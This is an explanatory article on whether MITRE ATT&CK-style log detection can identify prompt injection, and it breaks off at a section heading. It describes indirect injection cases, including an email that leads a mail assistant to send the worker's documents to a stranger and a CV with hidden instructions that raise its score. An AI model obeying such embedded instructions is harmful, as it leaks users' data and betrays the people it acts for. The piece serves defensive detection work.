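# Can prompt injection be detected from observable records, as ATT&amp;CK detects other attacks?

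## What are ATT&amp;CK-style detection and prompt injection?

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it, and security teams use it to decide what to look for in their logs. Prompt injection is a newer attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of those of the people who run or use it. ATT&CK-style detection depends on the traces an attack leaves in a log. Whether it can detect prompt injection depends on what traces an injection leaves and whether ordinary use leaves the same ones.

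### How a defender detects behaviour

According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on ATT&CK started in 2013 for a research project on how records from the computers on a network could help detect intruders who were already inside. The researchers needed a common list of attacker behaviour to test their sensors against. Most entries come from public threat intelligence and incident reports, so the catalogue mainly describes what attackers have actually done. MITRE also draws on published research into new techniques, since attackers often adopt them quickly.

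In ATT&CK, a *tactic* is the attacker's reason for doing something, such as getting credentials. A *technique* is how the attacker does it. For example, an intruder may get credentials by dumping them, which means copying them from where a machine stores them. A *sub-technique* is a narrower description of the same behaviour, such as dumping credentials from a particular Windows store. A *procedure* is one specific implementation, with a given tool on a given system. Defenders mostly write detections for techniques and sub-techniques, because a detection that recognises the behaviour can still work when the attacker changes tools.

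*Telemetry* means the records that sensors and software produce about what happens on a system, such as an operating system's log of sign-ins or a mail server's log of messages. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre that works with companies, defines an "observable" as an event on a network or system, benign or malicious, that a defender can see. To pick out the malicious events, defenders use a *detection rule*, a query that runs over the telemetry and raises an alert when the records match a pattern.

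Password guessing is a common example. An attacker who does not know a password has to try many, and the system logs every failure. A rule raises an alert when too many failures occur in a short time.

Published versions of this rule differ a good deal in their thresholds. For Windows, MITRE's *Brute Force Authentication Failures with Multi-Platform Log Correlation* (2025) describes a burst of failed sign-ins followed by a successful one. It suggests alerting after ten to fifteen failures within five to ten minutes, and each organisation can adjust both settings. *Multiple Logon Failure from the same Source Address*, a rule from Elastic, which sells log-analysis software, fires at 100 or more failures from one address against one machine within 60 seconds. MITRE's threshold is far lower, at one to three failures a minute, but its pattern also requires a successful sign-in at the end, which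 rules out many harmless bursts.

Such a rule can still raise false alarms. Datadog, a monitoring company, warns that a program trying to sign in with recently expired credentials can trigger its similar rule, *Multiple failed login attempts*. But the method generally works because guessing passwords unavoidably produces unusual records. The guesser fails repeatedly, and hardly anybody mistypes a password a hundred times in a minute.

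### What a language model reads

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Its *context* is the whole sequence it reads before answering.

Several parties usually contribute to the context. The application's developer supplies a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that normally comes before everything else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives the example of a financial assistant whose system prompt tells it to be concise. When a user asks for a company's net income in a certain quarter, the software looks up documents that seem relevant, finds an announcement of the company's results, and adds it to the context. The context now contains text from the developer, the user and the announcement's author. The model answers using all of this text, which it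 receives as one run of tokens with no separate channel for instructions.

A model on its own only produces text, so developers give it tools that let it act. The model writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the companion catalogue to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, mentions tools that connect to other applications, read public or private data, and execute code. The software then adds the result to the context, which the model reads before it decides on the next step. An *agent* is a program that repeats this loop to pursue a goal somebody has set. During one task, an agent may read a great deal of text that neither its developer nor its user wrote or has seen.

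### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to developers who join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as if a firm boundary separated the two. NIST similarly defines the attack as one that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. MITRE lists it in ATLAS as AML.T0051.

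In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the attack into the application, perhaps to make it reveal its system prompt or to misuse its tools. It often overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around the restrictions on what a model will say.

In *indirect* prompt injection, an attacker with no account or access to the system changes something that the model will later read. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) noted in *Not what you've signed up for* that earlier work had assumed a user prompting the model directly. They instead placed instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and showed that the attack worked on real products, including the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing search engine. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a risk overview for industry and public authorities, names websites, emails and documents as carriers of such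 instructions, and adds that the text can take a form that the model processes but human readers don't see on the screen.

ATLAS also has an entry for *triggered* injection, in which a user action or system event activates the attack. The injected text may have been in the victim's environment for some time before that.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, so the suspicious queries come from the attacker's own account. NIST suggests that a company that logs user activity may be able to spot such attacks and ban the users responsible. In indirect injection, the logged account belongs to someone who has done nothing wrong and is often the victim.

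David C gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. An applicant hides instructions for the model in the CV, and the model follows them when it scores the applicant. The model uses no tools, and the recruiter sees only a good score.

### The running example: an assistant that handles mail

An assistant with tools gives a defender more to look at. Suppose that an office worker has an AI assistant which reads incoming mail and can send mail from the worker's account. Its system prompt tells it to summarise new messages and deal with routine requests. One morning a message arrives from a stranger. Most of it looks like normal business correspondence, but one passage is aimed at the assistant and not at the worker, and its purpose is to have the assistant send some of the worker's documents to an address of the stranger's choosing.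 If the attack succeeds, events run as follows:

1. The mail server accepts the message and logs the sender, the recipient and the time.
2. The assistant's software copies the text of the message into the model's context, behind the system prompt.
3. The model reads the context and writes a tool call that asks for an email with the documents attached.
4. The software carries out the call, and the mail server logs an outgoing message from the worker's account.

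Each of these steps also happens in ordinary use. Suppose a worker has told the assistant to handle routine requests from suppliers. A supplier writes to ask for a signed form, and the assistant sends it. This exchange also involves an incoming message, a context, a tool call and an outgoing message.

Some security engineers would refuse to build this assistant. David C endorses a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. A stranger has no right to send mail from the worker's account, so the assistant should not have that right while it is reading a stranger's message. The example breaks this rule, which makes it a useful test because detection has to catch attacks that the design does not prevent.

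### Visibility and separability

Whether an attack can be detected from records depends on two properties. *Visibility* means that the attack leaves a record. *Separability* means that this record differs from the records of ordinary use. Password guessing has both, because the system logs each failed attempt and honest users rarely fail many times in quick succession.

An operator can get visibility into the mail assistant fairly easily. David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. An operator who logs the full input has a record of the stranger's passage, including any text that was invisible on the worker's screen.

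That does not make attacks separable from ordinary events. A detection rule works only from the record, so it cannot tell an attack from a harmless event if both leave identical records. Real records are seldom identical, and separability is usually a matter of degree. Two rates describe it: how often a rule fires on attacks, and how often it fires on ordinary events. The second rate has to be very low when ordinary events are plentiful. If a company's assistants read 10,000 harmless messages a day and a rule fires on 1% of them, the security team gets 100 false alerts a day, however many real attacks the rule also finds.

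The complete log of the assistant's prompts contains the stranger's passage, but it also contains every other message that asked for something. Requests are common in office mail, so text that addresses the assistant is a better clue, though an honest sender who knows that an assistant sorts the mail might address it too. The worker could also legitimately give the assistant the same order in the same words. The stranger's version is an attack because the stranger had no authority to give the order. A log that stores the context as one block of text may not show who wrote which part. A log that recorded the author of each part might better separate attacks from legitimate requests, so whether an attack is separable depends on which record is used.

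Prompt injection may have good visibility but poor separability, a difficulty security teams faced with other techniques well before language models. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* calls an ATT&CK technique an "ambiguous technique" when its observables are not enough to establish malicious intent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) remarks that people who write detections end up having to "infer motive from security logs".

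The claim that ATT&CK-style detection "survives" prompt injection could therefore mean any of three things. The weakest is that the attack gets recorded. This is nearly always true if the operator keeps full logs, and the record helps an investigator who already knows that something went wrong find out how.

A much stronger claim is that the record distinguishes the attack, so that a rule could pick the stranger's message out of the day's mail without raising too many false alerts for the security team to handle. The record might be the prompt, the model's internal activity, or information about where each piece of text came from. Such a rule would be the closest equivalent to the password rule.

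An intermediate claim is that only the consequences of an injection are distinguishable. The message passes for ordinary mail, but the assistant then sends documents to an address that the worker has never written to, and a rule that watches outgoing mail raises an alert. Such an alert may be well worth having, but the rule detects documents leaving the company, so it would also fire if a thief with the worker's password had sent them. It also tends to fire late, when the mail is on its way or already gone. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an injection before it works, and that failed tool calls could give an earlier warning, much as failed sign-ins reveal a password guesser. The article presents this as likely but offers no measurements. Both kinds of warning require the injection to cause something unusual. In the recruitment example, it causes only a good score,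 which well-qualified applicants also get.

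## How does ATT&amp;CK link a technique to the records that reveal it?

ATT&CK stores the link between a technique and the records that reveal it as a series of references, which a defender can follow from the technique to a particular log and an event number in it. MITRE publishes the ATT&CK catalogue in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats. Each entry is an *object* with its own identifier and a set of fields, some of which hold the identifiers of other objects.

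### From a technique to a log

According to MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX*, each technique is paired with a *detection strategy*. Each strategy covers exactly one technique or sub-technique and points to it through a relationship object labeled "detects". Apart from its name and version details, a strategy is mostly a list of *analytics*, typically one to three, with one for each platform.

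An analytic describes what to look for on a single platform, such as Windows or Linux. MITRE's *Analytic Schema* requires both the description and the one platform. An analytic can also list log sources and *mutable elements*, which are values that each organisation sets for itself, such as the length of a time window. Each mutable element comes with a short explanation of why a defender might need to change it.

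Both lists are optional, so an analytic can meet the format's requirements without naming any log. The existence of a detection strategy therefore does not prove that a technique leaves a usable trace.

The last object in the chain is the *data component*, which represents a specific kind of event, such as the creation of a process (a running program). It contains a description of the event and a list of the *log sources* where the event appears. Each log source is a pair of text strings, a *name* for the log and a *channel* for the type of event within it. In the example from MITRE's *Data Component Schema*, process creation appears on Windows under the name "sysmon" and channel "1", and on Linux under "auditd" and "SYSCALL". Log sources are stored inside their data component rather than as separate objects, so an analytic that refers to one must give the component's identifier as well as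 the name and channel.

Because the pairs are plain text, small inconsistencies can break the match. The changelog in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Data Components* lists several repairs MITRE made between versions 18 and 19. MITRE changed "azure:signinLogs" to "azure:signinlogs" in some components and removed separate entries that listed the same two Windows sign-in events in opposite orders.

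### An example: reading credentials from LSASS

The Local Security Authority Subsystem Service, or LSASS, is the Windows process that handles sign-ins. After a user signs in, it keeps credentials in its memory. An intruder with administrator rights on the machine can read that memory and use the credentials to get into other machines.

MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020) covers this behaviour as sub-technique T1003.001, LSASS Memory. MITRE lists dozens of groups and tools that have done it, including the attackers in the 2016 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply. Intruders use either software made for the purpose or ordinary administration tools, including the Windows Task Manager.

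The entry's detection strategy is DET0363. It has only one analytic, AN1030, because the sub-technique applies only to Windows. In MITRE's *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025), AN1030 describes a "non-privileged or abnormal" process that tries to open LSASS with full access, then dumps memory, creates a file or changes the registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

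A Windows program cannot ordinarily read another program's memory directly. It first opens the other process, which means asking the operating system for a *handle*, a reference to that process that carries certain rights. A number called the *access mask* encodes those rights, and in AN1030 the value for full access is 0x1F0FFF.

The analytic refers to five data components, each with a log and one or more event numbers:

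| Data component | Log | Event number | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process Access (DC0035) | Sysmon | 10 | One process opened another |
| Process Creation (DC0032) | Sysmon | 1 | A new process started |
| File Creation (DC0039) | Sysmon | 11 | A process created or overwrote a file |
| Windows Registry Key Modification (DC0063) | Sysmon | 13, 14 | A process set a registry value, or renamed a key or value |
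| User Account Metadata (DC0013) | Windows Security | 4673 | A process called a privileged system service |

Four of the five depend on Sysmon (System Monitor), a Microsoft tool. *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024) describes it as a Windows service and device driver that writes system activity to the event log but does not analyze it.

Event 10 is the one closest to the theft. EventSentry's *Event ID 10* lists thirteen fields for it, including the time, the program that opened the other process, the target program, the access granted and the user account of each program. For AN1030, a defender would look for events where the target is the LSASS program file and the access field contains the chosen mask.

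Suppose an intruder runs a dumping tool on an office PC. Sysmon writes event 1 when the tool starts, event 10 when it opens LSASS, and event 11 when it saves a copy of LSASS memory to disk. Programs start and save files all day, so events 1 and 11 would not attract attention on their own. A rule based on AN1030 would connect them to the LSASS access because they involve the same process and happen close together.

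MITRE leaves five values for the defender to tune:

- AccessMask is the level of access that counts as suspicious. It starts at 0x1F0FFF, and a defender can narrow the condition to reduce noise.
- TimeWindow is the longest allowed gap between the opening of LSASS and the file or registry change. MITRE suggests five minutes as an example.
- ParentProcessName is for a list of legitimate tools, such as antivirus software, that open LSASS as part of their work.
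- DumpFilePath contains folders where memory dumps tend to end up, such as the temporary folder.
- CommandLinePattern contains pieces of text that are typical of dumping commands.

AN1030 consists of a written description and a list of parameters, which somebody still has to turn into a query for the company's own log system. That person also has to decide what counts as an "abnormal" process, which requires knowing which programs in the company normally open LSASS. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *LSASS Memory*, an administrator may even need to access LSASS memory in the same way as an attacker.

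### How the links developed

ATT&CK linked techniques to telemetry before it had its present structure. The first version of its data files, from January 2018, had a field on each technique for its data sources. *MITRE ATT&CK™* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains that the field's values came from a fixed list so that defenders could work out, for example, which techniques they could detect by monitoring processes.

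Each technique also had free-text notes on detection. Strom and colleagues wanted these to recommend general methods rather than any company's product, and to make clear when a technique could not be detected. The catalogue already included the notes in April 2018, and MITRE added a field for them to the data files that October.

Neither field was very precise. "Process monitoring" could refer to many different events, and software could not easily use advice written in prose. In October 2021 MITRE turned data sources and data components into objects. The data source "Process", for instance, contained components for process creation and process access, and each component had "detects" links to the techniques it could help reveal. But each link connected a single component to a technique, and the model had no object for a sequence that involved several components, such as access to LSASS followed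 by a new file.

Analytics filled that gap in version 18 (October 2025). Beard's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework* quotes Lex Crumpton, who leads the defensive side of ATT&CK, as calling the change "nothing short of a complete restructuring". According to *Updates* (2025), detection strategies replaced the detection notes, and MITRE deprecated data sources. It kept data components, which now contain the log sources. The old data source objects remain in the files so that existing software keeps working, but MITRE plans to remove them in version 4.0.0 of its specification.

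MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 703 detection strategies, 1,770 analytics and 106 data components for version 20 of the Enterprise part of ATT&CK, which covers company computers, networks and cloud services. Version 18 had 691 strategies, 1,739 analytics and the same number of components. Version 20, released in October 2026, also added some AI-related techniques.

In version 18, the number of strategies equalled the number of techniques and sub-techniques. Version 20 has 703 strategies for 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so almost everything in the Enterprise catalogue has a listed way to detect it. This doesn't show that the detection works in practice, because the format doesn't require an analytic to name a log and the counts don't measure how well any analytic performs.

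MITRE describes nearly two thousand ways of looking for attacks, but these use only about a hundred kinds of event, or data components, so many techniques share the same records. MITRE's *Process Access* (2021) lists about 80 strategies that use this one component across company, mobile and industrial systems. They cover behaviour as different as recording keystrokes and hiding code inside another program. An investigator can therefore learn little from an event 10 alone about which technique is under way, or whether there is an attack at all.

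### Matching real sensors to ATT&CK

The products a company buys or installs record events under their own names and numbers, so someone has to work out which ATT&CK objects, such as "Process Access", those events belong to. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense did this for a number of common products in a project called Sensor Mappings to ATT&CK. The Center defines a *sensor* as an agent or service that can detect or measure information on a computer or network in real time.

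The Center for Threat-Informed Defense matched each sensor's events to ATT&CK's data sources and components. In its *Sysmon* table, event 10 corresponds to Process Access and event 1 to Process Creation. The table still groups components under data sources, as ATT&CK did before version 18.

A defender can use such a table to plan what to collect. Someone worried about LSASS would follow the chain from T1003.001 to Process Access, look up that component in the table, and find that Sysmon event 10 can supply the record. If none of the company's sensors supplied it, the company would have a gap in its visibility. Since version 18, ATT&CK's own data components have also named logs and event numbers.

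The match is often inexact. Sysmon's event 12 covers both the creation and deletion of registry objects, so the Center maps it to two components. MITRE lists Sysmon's event 25, which signals tampering with a process, among the log sources for Process Access, but the Center's table has no row for it. AN1030 places Windows event 4673 under User Account Metadata, a component for facts about an account, such as a username, even though the event records something that a process did.

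The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* warns more generally that an event cannot always perfectly detect the behaviour it maps to, because sensor events and ATT&CK objects are at different levels of abstraction. Sysmon's event 10 records that one process opened another. This may be credential theft, but Russinovich and Garnier point out that some diagnostic programs repeatedly open other processes to check on them. They advise turning event 10 on only with filters that remove the expected cases, because it can otherwise flood the log. However, later rules cannot find events that the filters kept out of the log.

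A mapping therefore shows that an event is visible, but not whether it distinguishes attacks from ordinary use. Security teams easily confuse the two. Many measure their defences with a coloured chart of ATT&CK in which green means they have a rule for a technique. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) argues that two companies can show the same green square but differ greatly in their ability to detect the attack.

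One reason is that attackers can carry out a technique in several ways, which Feffer calls *implementations*. An intruder can create a scheduled task on Windows through the command line, through a scripting tool or by changing the registry directly. Each method creates the task but produces different events. If researchers know of eight implementations and a company's rules detect two, Feffer would report coverage of 2/8 instead of colouring the technique's square green.

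Feffer also rates each signal's *robustness*, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or change the signal, and its *precision*, which is much the same as separability. A file name scores badly on robustness because the attacker chooses it. To automate these ratings, the Center extended its sensor research from whole events to the individual fields in Sysmon and Windows Security events. This improves on the older mappings because a rule for LSASS depends on the contents of event 10's fields at least as much as on the event number.

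### What the scheme assumes

The LSASS example works because Windows and Sysmon happen to meet the requirements of ATT&CK's model. MITRE does not list these requirements, but three are clear from how the chain works: a sensor must be in the right place, the event must have a definite form, and the attacker must not be able to avoid causing it.

#### The behaviour crosses a boundary where a sensor sits

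Windows keeps the memory of each process separate, so a program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to access another process's memory. According to Techbrunch, Sysmon captures process access through callbacks in the kernel. These callbacks notify Sysmon's driver when one process requests to open another, so Sysmon monitors a step that the attacker has to take.

Sensors elsewhere may miss the same behaviour completely. *TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019) notes that sensors at the edge of a network reveal little of what an intruder does between breaking in and taking data out. It also notes that most evidence of malicious behaviour is short-lived, so a sensor has to be running at the time to capture it.

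Some platforms offer fewer places to put a sensor. In version 20, MITRE adjusted its detection strategies for mobile phones because Android and iOS limit what can be observed.

The mail assistant's operator can log events at the mail server and at the point where the software copies a message into the model's context. But the stranger's passage takes effect inside the model, which processes the whole context as one sequence of tokens. The model has no counterpart to the kernel that would require one part of the context to request access before it could influence another.

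#### The event has a type and fields

Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* describes an event as a structured record of what happened, when, which process was involved and in what circumstances. Event 10 always means one process opened another, and its access field always contains an access mask, so a rule can compare that field with a number without interpreting anything.

ATT&CK's analytics depend on this regularity. Daszczyszak and colleagues explain that a good data model connects the actions an analyst wants to find with the fields a sensor can provide. They use the Cyber Analytics Repository, an earlier MITRE project that describes what attackers do in terms of objects, actions and fields, independently of any product.

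Even well-structured events need to be interpreted together. Microsoft stresses that no single Sysmon event indicates malicious activity by itself, and advises investigators to connect events into timelines. But each event in the timeline has a known meaning.

A log of the assistant's prompts can also have fields, such as the time, user and full text. But the injection is a passage inside the text field, with no type or fields of its own, so a rule has to interpret the text to find it.

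#### The attacker cannot reach the goal without causing the event

An intruder generally has to open LSASS to read its memory from another process, whichever tool they use. Daszczyszak and colleagues argue more broadly that the technology limits which techniques an attacker can use, so the attacker has to use a known one or put substantial resources into inventing another.

This is plausible as a claim about attackers' effort, and it explains why detections for techniques tend to last longer than lists of malicious files, but it guarantees nothing. Strom and colleagues report that ATT&CK had 96 techniques when MITRE released it in 2015, and the Enterprise catalogue now has 706 techniques and sub-techniques. Much of that growth comes from covering more platforms and dividing techniques more finely, so it does not show that attackers invented hundreds of new methods, but it does suggest that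 the set of known techniques is less settled than it would have to be for the argument to hold.

When several of Feffer's implementations lead to the same result, a defender needs either an event that all of them cause or a separate rule for each. Even an event they all cause is not enough to identify an attack if ordinary users also cause it all the time, which is why Feffer rates precision separately from robustness.

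The steps a prompt injection attacker cannot avoid depend on the attacker's goal. In the running example, the stranger cannot get the worker's documents without a tool call and an outgoing email. The job applicant who hides instructions in a CV needs only a score, which the model produces for every applicant.

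## Where do records already fail to tell an attack from normal use?

LSASS is an easy case for ATT&CK because few programs have any reason to open that process, and a company can list the ones that do. Many other techniques leave records that ordinary work could also produce, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls their observables "indistinguishable from benign behavior". These techniques are a fairer baseline for prompt injection, since ATT&CK includes them even though the records they leave are often not enough to identify an attack.

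### Legitimate tools and valid accounts

Attackers who *live off the land* use tools already on the victim's systems. A business may depend on the same tools, so it can't simply remove them (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2025). Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found attackers working this way in a campaign that hit a transport organisation, government ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers manipulated and stole data with batch scripts, text files of commands that Windows carries out in order. Administrators use batch scripts for backups and updates, so an investigator learns little from a record that one ran.

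According to Last Week in AI, CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report classed 82% of detections as malware-free. This suggests that intruders often don't use malware. The figure doesn't measure how often their activity looked like normal use, and it excludes attacks that nobody detected.

Stolen passwords cause a similar problem. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists the technique Valid Accounts (T1078) under four tactics, because an attacker can use a working account to get in, stay in, gain further rights or avoid notice. The password rule described earlier counts failed sign-ins, but an intruder who already has the right password produces one successful sign-in, just as the account's owner does.

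The intruder may still sign in from an unusual place or at an unusual hour, but a dishonest employee may not do even that. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense planned to extend its work on ambiguous techniques to insiders in 2026.

### Inferring intent from context

*Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) gives the example of System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016), in which an intruder looks up a machine's network settings. A support technician fixing a connection does the same. Defenders don't usually build alerts on such techniques, and sometimes only a forensic investigation can establish what happened.

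The project's method is to add information that the event alone doesn't provide. It uses three kinds of context:

- *Peripheral-level context* is outside intelligence about threats to the company or its industry. It mainly helps with what attackers do before they break in, such as reconnaissance.
- *Chain-level context* consists of other techniques that occur before, after or at the same time as the one in question.
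- *Technique-level context* is detail about a single technique: who acted and with what privileges, what commands or settings were involved, when it happened, and where in the network.

A defender can combine these clues with *direct correlation*, which requires every action in a chain to occur. It suits a known campaign or tool, especially when each action depends on the success of the one before. When the defender has only a general idea of what the attacker will do, Feffer and colleagues recommend *loose correlation*, which counts how many different analytics have fired and raises an alert when the count exceeds a threshold.

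Their example of loose correlation is discovery, the stage in which an intruder finds out what is on a network. One analytic detects attempts to gather information about a machine, and another detects searches for shared folders on other machines. Both activities are common, and on a normal day they may occur on different systems. They become suspicious when several kinds of discovery activity cluster around one system or user.

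Suppose a company raises an alert when the same user triggers four different discovery analytics within an hour. A technician who checks network settings on twenty machines triggers the same analytic twenty times, which counts only once. An intruder who has just gained access may look up the network settings, the machine's details, the shared folders and the list of accounts, which triggers four different analytics. None of these lookups is suspicious alone, but few people need all four within an hour. An administrator making an inventory of a new office might, so the rule can still raise false alarms.

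Loose correlation works here because a new intruder has a lot to find out, which takes many steps. A defender has less to count with the mail assistant, because the stranger's message may lead to only one tool call. Instructions hidden in a CV cause no further steps.

Telling an attack from normal use also depends on which logs a defender collects. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) sets two conditions for the minimum telemetry a defender needs. A log source has to contain observables that distinguish malicious from benign activity, and it has to be good enough to justify the cost of collecting it. The paper scores sources on six metrics: fidelity, noise and timeliness, which describe the log itself, and robustness, coverage and context, which depend on the attack technique.

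These scores rank sources against one another, so the best source for a technique may still be a poor one. Cunningham and Feffer say the project's member companies tested and validated the scoring, but give no figures for false positives. They ask defenders to try the method and report how their false positives and missed detections change.

Some of ATT&CK's own analytics also depend on context. *Detection of User Execution* (2025), which MITRE revised in October 2026, covers industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities. In one of its analytics, MITRE now advises defenders to alert only when there is both a violation of the site's policy on who may connect and from where, by an account, device or session, and other evidence, such as a configuration change. This requires a site to have written down what is allowed, and few offices have such a policy for who may send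 which document to whom.

### Scoring how hard a signal is to avoid

Summiting the Pyramid, the research programme behind Feffer's ratings of robustness and precision, began with robustness. It is meant to show defenders which of their rules an attacker could easily evade, so that they can base their rules on signals that are harder to avoid.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting The Pyramid v2.0.0* sorts signals into five levels. Level 1 is for "ephemeral values" such as a file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, which changes whenever the file does. Level 2 covers signals tied to tools the attacker brings, and level 3 covers signals tied to tools already present. Level 4 signals belong to some implementations of a technique, and level 5 signals are core to the technique itself. A second scale records where in the system a signal arises. For events on a computer,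 it runs from applications down to the kernel, because an attacker may be able to bypass events generated higher up.

Indirect prompt injection has a signal that would score high on this scale, because the attacker's text has to enter the model's context. A rule that fired whenever outside text entered the context would be very hard to evade, but it would also fire on every harmless message the assistant reads.

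### Social engineering as a technique

Among ATT&CK's older problems, persuading a person is the closest to prompt injection. MITRE added Social Engineering (T1684) in version 19, in April 2026. *Social Engineering* (2026) describes attackers who get people to reset passwords, approve payments, disclose information or run software. They use email, calls, help desks and other normal business channels, which make the requests look routine and keep "technical indicators" to a minimum. MITRE says impersonation, one of the two sub-techniques, often targets people whose job or access lets them carry out the attacker's goal.

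ATT&CK pairs T1684 with the detection strategy DET0899. MITRE's *Detect Social Engineering* (2026) lists five analytics, all based on the same sequence, in which someone receives a message or request and soon afterwards does something sensitive that their account permits.

| Analytic | Platform | What the user does after the interaction | Settings the defender can tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN2033 | Office suites | Changes file sharing, enters credentials, gives an app access or approves a payment | Time since the message, trusted domains, payment amount |
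| AN2034 | Online services | Resets a password, changes a role, shares data externally or creates an access token | Days since the requester's last contact, distance between sign-ins, off-hours |
| AN2035 | Windows | Runs new content, or enters credentials before a new sign-in | Time since the message, programs that Office may start, time to watch for new sign-ins |
| AN2036 | macOS | Runs a downloaded script or installer | Time since the download, known installers |
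| AN2037 | Linux | Runs copied commands, changes credentials or adds a login key | Time since the message, known administration scripts |

Suppose the office worker has no AI assistant, and the stranger persuades the worker directly to share a folder. The rule AN2033 could connect the stranger's message in the mail log with the change in the sharing log. It raises an alert if the stranger's domain isn't on the trusted list and the worker doesn't normally share files with outsiders.

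AN2033 mentions "suspicious" communications, but the logs it lists are used to identify them by circumstances, such as an external sender or a first contact from another organisation. Nobody has to judge whether the wording is manipulative, but an honest new supplier who asks for a shared folder looks the same as an attacker. The trusted list helps only with known partners, and MITRE notes that an attacker may break into accounts at one organisation to impersonate its staff to another.

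In DET0899, AN2035 and AN2037 both have a setting for the time since a message, but neither lists a log of messages, so a defender has to find one elsewhere. An ordinary phone call may leave a record of only its time and number. MITRE explains what each setting does, but doesn't suggest starting values or measure how well the analytics work.

D3FEND, another MITRE project, has a similar gap. It catalogues defensive techniques and connects attacks to the digital artifacts they involve, such as files or processes. It lists no artifacts yet for social engineering, T1684 (MITRE's *Social Engineering*), or for indirect prompt injection (MITRE's *Indirect*), so attacks on language models are not the only ones with missing artifacts.

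### How a persuaded model differs from a persuaded person

In both cases, the attacker sends words through a channel that exists to receive them, and a person or program with legitimate access acts on them. The logs show an authorised account taking an authorised action. DET0899's approach applies quite directly to the mail assistant, where defenders can look for a message from a new sender followed by the worker's account sending documents to an unfamiliar address. Restricting access is a remedy in both cases. Unit 42 names excessive access rights as one of the conditions that make social engineering work, and an assistant that can't send documents to strangers is a much less useful target.

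ATT&CK nevertheless lists prompt injection separately from T1684. Version 20 has entries for direct and indirect prompt injection, which Rees shows under Execution, while T1684 is under Stealth. The tactics differ because MITRE classifies the attacker's purpose differently. This doesn't change a defender's logs, though other differences do affect detection.

#### Memory and reporting

An employee can remember a strange call and report it to the security team. Sophos' *Social Engineering* urges companies to let staff, particularly on help desks, refuse suspicious requests and to give them an easy way to report them. One reported refusal can then warn everyone else. This doesn't always work because, as Microsoft notes, a skilled social engineer ends the contact without making the target suspicious. But once documents are found to be missing, an investigator can still ask the employee what happened.

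A model normally can't remember an exchange that has left its context unless the surrounding software saved it. An investigator can put the log back into the context and ask the model why it sent an email, but the answer will be new text based on the log, not a memory of the exchange. A developer can also tell the assistant to report suspicious messages as it reads them, but those reports depend on the same model that the attacker is trying to influence.

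An investigator who already suspects an attack may still find a full log of the model's context better evidence than a person's memory, since nobody has a comparable record of what an employee heard on the phone.

#### Speed and number of actions

Four of DET0899's five analytics use the time between an interaction and an action, and the fifth, AN2034, looks for actions "shortly after" an interaction. A quick response from a person can be informative, because people may otherwise put off a request or ask a colleague about it. The mail assistant answers both honest and hostile messages within seconds or minutes, so a short gap doesn't make its action suspicious, though it still helps connect the action to the message that probably caused it.

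Off-hours activity is also a poor sign of an attack when an agent works all night, and the distance between sign-ins is uninformative if the agent always runs in the same data centre. A new requester or an unfamiliar domain can still stand out, unless the agent's job is to deal with strangers.

An agent may also take many actions before anyone reads the first alert. If a company runs the same assistant for every employee, one message sent to a hundred copies may work on many of them, whereas a caller would have to persuade each employee separately. The resulting burst of similar actions could make the attack easier to detect, but perhaps only after the attacker has the documents. An agent with a narrow job may behave more regularly than a person, though, which would make unusual actions easier to notice.

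#### Attacks without an unusual action

In the recruitment example, DET0899's approach fails even when a dishonest CV fools a human recruiter, because no sensitive or unusual action follows. This problem existed before language models, but a model can make the same misjudgement for every employer that uses it.

#### Knowing who is asking

Social engineers often have to lie about who they are, because most employees know that a stranger can't give them orders. A company can check the identity they claim. MITRE recommends extra verification for help desk resets, approvals and requests to give apps access, and a call to the real supplier exposes anyone impersonating it.

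A stranger who writes to the mail assistant may not need to impersonate anyone. According to *AI Prompt Injection*, an advisory from the data security company Cohesity, models cannot reliably distinguish a developer's instructions from those an attacker has put in a document. The assistant may therefore follow instructions in the stranger's email even if every log shows the correct sender address.

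## What is lost when instructions and data enter a model together?

The mail assistant can follow a stranger's order because the model receives that order in the same form as the worker's instructions. The software that assembled the model's input had information about who wrote each part. How the model uses that information depends on its training.

### From separate messages to one sequence

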